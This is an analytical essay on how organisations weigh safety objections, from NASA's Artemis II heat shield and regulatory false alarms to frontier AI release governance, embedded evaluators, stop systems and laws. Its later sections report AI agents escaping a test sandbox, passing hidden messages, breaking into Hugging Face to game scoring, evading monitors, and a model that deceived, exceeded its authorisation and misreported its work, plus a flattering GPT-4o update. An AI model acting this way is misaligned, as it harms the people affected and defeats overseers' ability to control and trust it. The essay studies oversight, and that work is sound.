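Before the Artemis II flight, Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who had not taken part in NASA's investigation, put the risk of the shield failing at between one in five and one in 50, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. Even if the risk was one in five, the crew had an 80% chance of returning safely, so the safe landing is only weak evidence against that estimate. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the flight should still give the higher one a 45% chance after the landing.

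The condition of the shield is much better evidence than the landing, because the two sides had made different predictions about it. NASA predicted that the shorter skip would greatly reduce the damage, and Camarda wrote that it would do little to prevent it. If the new path had not changed the early losses, engineers might have found around 40 damaged spots. They found nine, so NASA was right about this, or at least much closer. The flight is a weaker test of Camarda's other criticism, that NASA could not predict how a crack would grow, because the shield cracked much less this time.

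Camarda had also told Wattles that the crew would probably return safely, so their return doesn't refute him. He was more afraid that a success would convince NASA that its decision-making was sound. Olivas similarly said that people who get lucky sometimes persuade themselves they are better than they are. NASA has been overconfident before. In the early 1980s it put the chance of a fatal shuttle failure at roughly one in 100,000, but it lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

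NASA's decision should be judged by what the agency knew in January. By then it had found a mechanism, reproduced it in the laboratory, changed the flight path and given at least one sceptic wide access to the evidence. But the decision was final before the critics met, and the first flight on the new path would carry people. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had volunteered on an advisory team for the investigation, had no strong fears for the crew but called the risk moderate, not low. On this record, overruling Camarda was defensible, though it would have been easier to defend if NASA had let him present his case and answered it in writing.

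### Four false alarms out of 88

Regulators' decisions offer a larger set of suspected false alarms. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which critics said regulators had overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk did not exist.

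Four of the 88 cases met both conditions: warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, extra planting in 1971 in response to a maize disease, and mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. In most of the rest, no regulator had acted, the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions.

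Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could make almost any risk look real. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner later accepted that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stood by the finding that genuine false alarms were few.

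Hansen and Tickner's entry on acid rain shows how much their sorting of cases depends on wording. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal assessment found most forests unharmed but some sensitive high-altitude ones damaged, so Hansen and Tickner classed the risk as real. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the alarm was in proportion to the damage.

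The study is even less useful for judging how often decision-makers are right to overrule a warning, because it excludes every alarm that regulators did not act on. For example, health agencies rejected the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and kept recommending the vaccine. Large studies found no link, so the agencies were right to overrule the warning, but this false alarm is not among the four. The four cases out of 88 also do not give a rate of false alarms, because the 88 were cases somebody had complained about, not a sample of all warnings or all regulations.

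Swine flu was a false alarm that officials had good reason to act on. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus resembling the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. Until then, new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Earlier pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968, so a vaccine that prevented losses on that scale would have been worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% to 3.5%. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

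The government handled an objection to the programme less well. At a meeting in March 1976, a member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. Some experts say that the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few members talked it over during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. That was a serious reason, but because they did not give it in the meeting, the member who had objected could not question it, and nobody had to work out how long distribution would take.

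### Comparisons that would be better evidence

An organisation could log every safety objection on the day a specialist raises it, along with the specialist's estimate of the risk, and record the outcome whatever managers decide. Researchers could then replace the invented numbers in the table of 1,000 launches with real ones. To limit hindsight bias, they could give outside specialists only the file as it stood on the day of the decision and ask whether they would have overruled the objection. The log would still omit concerns that people kept to themselves. It also couldn't show what would have happened if managers had overruled the objections they acted on, although engineers can sometimes find out by testing the rejected part.

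To help show whether specialists' objections predict problems, researchers could match each launch that drew an objection with one that did not but had similar hardware, a similar flight record and a similar deadline. They would then compare how often each group had failures or near misses. To study the effect of institutions, they could instead match equally well-supported warnings, one from an organisation whose safety office has its own budget and one from an organisation where the programme pays for safety work, and see which was more likely to change the decision. Matching can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, a problem that also limits the studies of drug approvals near deadlines.

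Reforms that reach different sites at different times allow a stronger comparison. Suppose a company with ten factories starts requiring written answers to safety objections, at five factories this year and at the other five next year. If the share of objections that change a decision rises from 10% to 25% at the first five, and from 10% to 15% at the others over the same year, the best estimate of the rule's effect is 10 percentage points. The company should choose the first five at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did. If it starts with factories that have just had accidents, managers there may be listening more closely anyway. Researchers would also need to check how many of the additional objections that changed decisions were right, because managers who gave in to every objection would produce an even larger rise.

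## Who decides on release at frontier AI companies

By the end of 2025, twelve frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, had published safety frameworks that set out their rules for releasing a model. These describe which dangers the company tests for, what protections it promises and, often less clearly, who decides whether to release a model. Outsiders can read these rules, but they have no log of the objections the companies receive, so they can't count how many were right or how many changed a decision.

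### The chain of decision at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The decision then goes through four steps.

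1. Staff test the model and report on what it can do, on the safeguards, and on the risk that would remain.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and accepts the remaining risk.
4. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

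These rules name the chief executive as the risk owner, but the chief executive also appoints the advisers and their chair, for one-year terms, and controls the money for carrying out the framework. The chief executive can decide without the advisers, who have no power to "filibuster". Changes to the framework are decided by the same process, with the chief executive making the decision unless the board steps in. Unlike the independent technical authority proposed for NASA, OpenAI's advisers don't control any requirements and can't refuse to waive them.

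The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy splits the release decision between the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, before going ahead with a model that needs stronger safeguards. Only the board can change the policy, and it must consult the Trust first. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gives the decision to internal committees, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, which must find the safety case adequate before general release.

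All three companies keep some discretion over outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the current wording, which appears in the first row below.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company, and outsiders "when available and feasible" | The company, and outsiders "as appropriate" | The company, and outsiders "as appropriate" |
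| Who writes the risk assessment | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside reviewers | Internal safety staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal committee |
| Who can overrule or delay | The board | The board | Not clearly stated |
| Who may amend the policy | Chief executive, on the group's advice; the board can reverse it | The board, after consulting the Trust | Not clearly stated |

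None of the three companies needs outside approval before a release. By contrast, Boeing's engineers certified the 737 MAX on behalf of a regulator that could refuse. The nearest thing to an independent check at the AI companies is the board, which can overrule the chief executive, but only if it learns of the problem and is willing to act.

The framework gives an OpenAI employee who objects some rights. Staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, unless the material is too sensitive, and they can report suspected breaches. OpenAI also promises to document the group's reasoning. This partly provides a written answer, but the framework does not require anyone to record the strongest objection next to the decision.

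### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

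| | Median score | Score from combining the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Only Anthropic described in detail anything close to a senior executive responsible for risk, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Three companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

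Several companies also measure their own risk against what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, show that overall risk did not rise much, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But Stelling and colleagues worry that if several companies reason this way, standards could fall at all of them.

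The grades cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. The scoring also required judgement, and most of the graders worked for SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management. Aviation may not be the right standard either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, and it is unfair to mark a company down for not using a measurement that doesn't exist. That excuse is weakest for governance, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor takes no new science. Governance is also where the gap between the median company and the best available practice is widest.

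### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI changed its practice substantially in 2026, mostly after its own systems had misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

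On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

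OpenAI tightened the rules because it couldn't show that Astra was below the Critical level, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to carry on. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had put the model at that level. Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite burden in 1986, when they were expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but eleven days after the warning about Astra, it was still promising to revise it. It was therefore writing the standard for a model it already had and had a commercial reason to release. OpenAI went on using the framework's levels. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report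 for two models released that November, lists both as Critical for cybersecurity.

The second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training bypassed restrictions that should have kept it off the internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other gaps. Work resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

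Both pauses count as decisions changed on safety grounds, and they were costly. OpenAI said its new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and that the security changes caused "great cost and delays" to research. Not all of its rivals followed. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported Anthropic's position that it did not need to slow down. A company that pauses alone may therefore fall behind, as in the race models described earlier.

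The pauses are weaker evidence than Astra of how OpenAI treats a specialist who warns it in advance. Both pauses followed an incident, and much of the first incident happened in public view. With Astra, the evidence was a set of test results, and the model had not yet been involved in an accident.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The danger may come well before release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that staff may give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. A framework that applied only to release would not cover that access.

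The reviews are less independent than they may sound. OpenAI writes that the advisory group and the board's committee "may" look at the decisions, so a review can apparently finish without involving either. But OpenAI reports that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the September incident, argues that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation. The September incident had shown one reason for caution, because the safety argument for that run relied on a false assumption about the network, and the model found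 the error before the reviewers did. This failure was more useful than that of the Nimrod safety case because OpenAI had written the assumption down and could tell which part of its argument was wrong.

### Two and a half hours and 35 seconds

In September, an OpenAI model run failed to stop automatically when it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI explained that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

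In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can halt any research job within 35 seconds. This figure and the earlier one measure different things, so the company did not necessarily become about 250 times faster.

| | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September incident | Staff have the alert | They shut the run down by hand | About 2½ hours |
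| Rule announced in August | Staff are paged about a likely breach of a critical security boundary | They pause the activity, unless they have shown it is a false alarm | 30 minutes |
| Control Room | The system receives an order to stop | The model can produce nothing more | At most 35 seconds |

The 35 seconds don't include the time spent noticing a problem and deciding what to do, and deciding seems to have taken much of the two and a half hours. OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Even if everyone meets these targets, a serious case could run for about an hour before anyone gives the order.

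The August rule is good because staff who are still unsure after 30 minutes are expected to stop, so an engineer doesn't have to win an argument at night against a colleague who wants the run to finish. But OpenAI had announced the rule a month before the September incident. If that alert was of the most serious kind, staff took five times as long as they were supposed to, so a better switch alone would not have solved the problem.

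Control Room helps with the decision in one way, by letting a monitoring system send the stop order without waiting for a person, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Each research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The model's software checks with Control Room before producing output, so a stop does not rely on the job obeying an instruction. If Control Room breaks down, everything stops by default.

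Someone still has to choose how sensitive the monitors are. If the monitors stop too many harmless runs, researchers will press for a higher threshold, and the people who set it work for the company that is losing time. The system also covers only research. It stops a job that has gone wrong, but has no bearing on whether the chief executive should release a model that passed its tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

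Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release, through an external connection like a customer's. They could find out what the model would do but not whether the company properly monitored its own agents. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

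Charnock and colleagues describe the first two attempts. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

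The chief executives then made larger promises. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

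| Assessor | What it examines | Details of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, with a longer study intended for 2027 |
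| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this a pilot, and critics compared it with what Altman had promised. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

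The rules on publication are more balanced. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unflattering findings, and Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its report. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

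The list of approved contacts is the more serious limit on hearing safety objections. A doubtful engineer could mention a vague worry to an embedded evaluator over lunch without filing a complaint. Hospital staff hesitated to raise that sort of concern through formal channels. But an engineer whose employer must join the conversation has good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October, which the company blamed on their handling of sensitive information, will not have made speaking up easier.

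Thezvi also objects that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose Amodei had given for the idea. The criticism is fair, although the studies look worthwhile and OpenAI has given outsiders much more than it did a year earlier. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route for serious unresolved concerns to reach the board and, if that fails, the government. They would give evaluators access to anything they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. Even then, the evaluators could only report and would have no power to stop a release.

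### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026, METR used internal data from Anthropic to publish its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

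Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to competitors, and anyone worried about a race should not want them spread. But the same reason could be used to withhold almost any strong evidence on this subject, and Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, made the decision itself.

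Readers could therefore learn METR's conclusion but could not check how METR reached it. Still, METR publicly contradicted the company it was assessing, which the hired auditors in Gujarat mostly failed to do. The public has to rely heavily on METR's reputation and on its freedom to say that the missing evidence mattered. A second evaluator with the same access, or a government body able to read the full text, could check the work without publishing anything useful to a rival.

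### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. The law mainly requires companies to write down their rules and report on them, and leaves the release decision with the company.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. These developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety framework that meets set criteria and, with some exceptions, assessment by qualified independent evaluators.

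California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage risks from using models internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. It is hard to show that a company has violated a framework that promises little, or only promises to "consider" things, so the law gives company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

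Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, goes further in checking compliance. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they meet the law's framework requirements. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what these laws have added in practice. It counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage as a systemic risk, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Before deployment, OpenAI must document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. Listing those conditions is valuable because it gives anyone who later objects something definite to point to. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the framework, and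 the company must publish and explain important ones within 30 days. The framework states only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts.

Staff who report dangers have some legal protection. California's act forbids developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer in another department who found the same danger would have to rely on general employment law. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

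No US federal statute requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. OpenAI has agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence rather than an act of Congress. Courts can act after a release. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

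Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, as new drugs have needed FDA approval since 1962. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

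## What happened to safety objections at frontier AI companies

OpenAI made two decisions in 2026 that needed no outside approval. Executives kept testing on schedule after employees had warned that the company was not watching its models closely enough, but the company dropped a planned release because its own tests had found problems.

### The warnings about monitoring

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman that DT Next reprinted. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. They also said that for months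 managers had dismissed questions about safety in testing or acted on them too slowly.

The attack on Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment, or sandbox, to contain them. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and AI agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. Since May, agents had been leaving each other messages on Artifactory, a server meant only for downloading software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several times when staff saw signs of trouble.

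| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had administrator control of the Artifactory server | Took the server offline, closed the gaps they knew of and restarted tests on 7 July |
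| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Stopped the tests and, by the next day, linked them to Hugging Face |

On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages, and the next day one got onto the internet through another flaw in the same server. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe (Fortune, 2026).

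The emails and the later signs failed to change anything for different reasons. The emails reached people who could act, but who refused, citing the schedule without addressing the hazard. The signs in May and June did not reach people that senior. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI wrote that in early July the board's existence was still "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. NASA's top managers were similarly unaware of the launch constraint on Challenger's boosters.

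The employees were probably right about the remedy as well as the hazard. OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, but had paid less attention to models in research tests. In August, when it knew what to look for, the company estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test run. Nobody has published the emails, so outsiders can't tell whether the two employees had asked for this kind of monitoring.

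OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the New York Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The technical report acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The point about hindsight has some merit, because earlier escapes had done less damage. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an employee who told Time that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. But staff restarted the tests after patching, and each escape that did no harm may have made the next one look routine, much as NASA came to accept burned O-rings.

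Outside specialists also had trouble getting companies to listen. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. Researchers at another group reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs, but their report made no progress until one of them wrote to friends at the company.

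The employees spoke anonymously to The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the newspaper's reporters saw the messages. No outsider has published an examination of why the executives refused. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but their work did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's own investigation.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, and The Free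 Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it scored worse in two safety evaluations. The model was also less likely to give up on a hard task. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits, since training a model to push through obstacles can also lead it to exceed those limits.

OpenAI changed its decision because of the specialists' findings. The specialists may not have had to argue for the change. The tests were part of preparing the release, so a bad result put the launch in question even if nobody wrote to an executive. OpenAI has not said publicly who made the final decision or whether anyone argued for launching.

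OpenAI lost less by holding the model back than it might have, because customers already had something new to use. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But OpenAI did give up a showpiece the day before its annual developer conference. The faults would also have bothered paying customers, because a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI may therefore have had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back.

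### Why two cases cannot isolate a cause

| | Warnings about monitoring | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the risk | Two employees raised it; executives judged it | Safety staff, through tests done before release |
| Time available | Months, but executives wanted the tests done as fast as possible | Days or weeks before an October launch |
| Cost of waiting | Later release of new models | A missed launch, with other new models already on sale |
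| Evidence | Concern about a missing safeguard | Worse results than the previous model |
| Outside scrutiny | Little before the break-in | Intense, after the break-in and several other incidents |

The two cases differ in five ways, and any one of these differences, or any combination of them, could explain equally well why one objection succeeded. That makes 31 possible explanations, and features missing from the table would add more. For example, test scores are harder to dismiss than a worry about what nobody is watching, and state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI by September.

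The cases aren't independent either, because the break-in changed the company that made the second decision. They also differ in kind, since one objection was about how to run tests and the other was about whether to sell a product, a decision for which OpenAI had a much better developed procedure.

Scrutiny was already intense when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's tests had put the model at its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that it was also better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI released it anyway, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful cyber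 actions. So measured danger and public attention were not enough to stop the release, though they did lead to restrictions. One plausible reason OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 differently is that a company can block requests to attack a network, but can't easily safeguard against a model that is wrong about what it has just done.

### GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025

Two earlier decisions at OpenAI suggest that time and the form of the evidence matter. In May 2024 the company launched GPT-4o, a model that handled speech and images as well as text. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The company replied that it had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The one-week schedule left specialists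 little time to find problems, and the launch date gave them a reason to avoid finding any.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to the company's review, published a week later, its standard tests and a trial with a sample of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, as researchers call this kind of flattery, so the testers had no measurements to support their concern. Roger Boisjoly had the same problem when he warned about the cold before Challenger's launch. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

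OpenAI then promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add tests for sycophancy. It also adopted a rule that problems such as deception could block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and users in trials liked the model. GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptiveness fell under that rule. If staff relied on it, their recognised ground for refusal in 2026 came from a mistake in 2025. The employees who wanted better monitoring had no similar rule to cite, because they were not objecting to a launch.

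### Three dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni was told the reason was talking too much to outside safety groups, took this to imply leaking secrets, and denied having done so.

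In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. The company wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it agreed with the three about preserving the ability to monitor models and bringing in outside assessors.

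Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI keeps the details private. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary critical of the company, points to an earlier dispute. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but a company with valuable secrets will sometimes have to dismiss people who mishandled them.

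The effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motive than on whether they know what the rules are. The three researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Until it does, a cautious engineer will probably tell an evaluator less than the company would allow.

### Objections at other companies

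The best-known objection at Anthropic was to the direction of the whole industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before receiving any shares, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as company promotion. But a company can't easily act on an objection this broad, because it isn't tied to a particular release or test.

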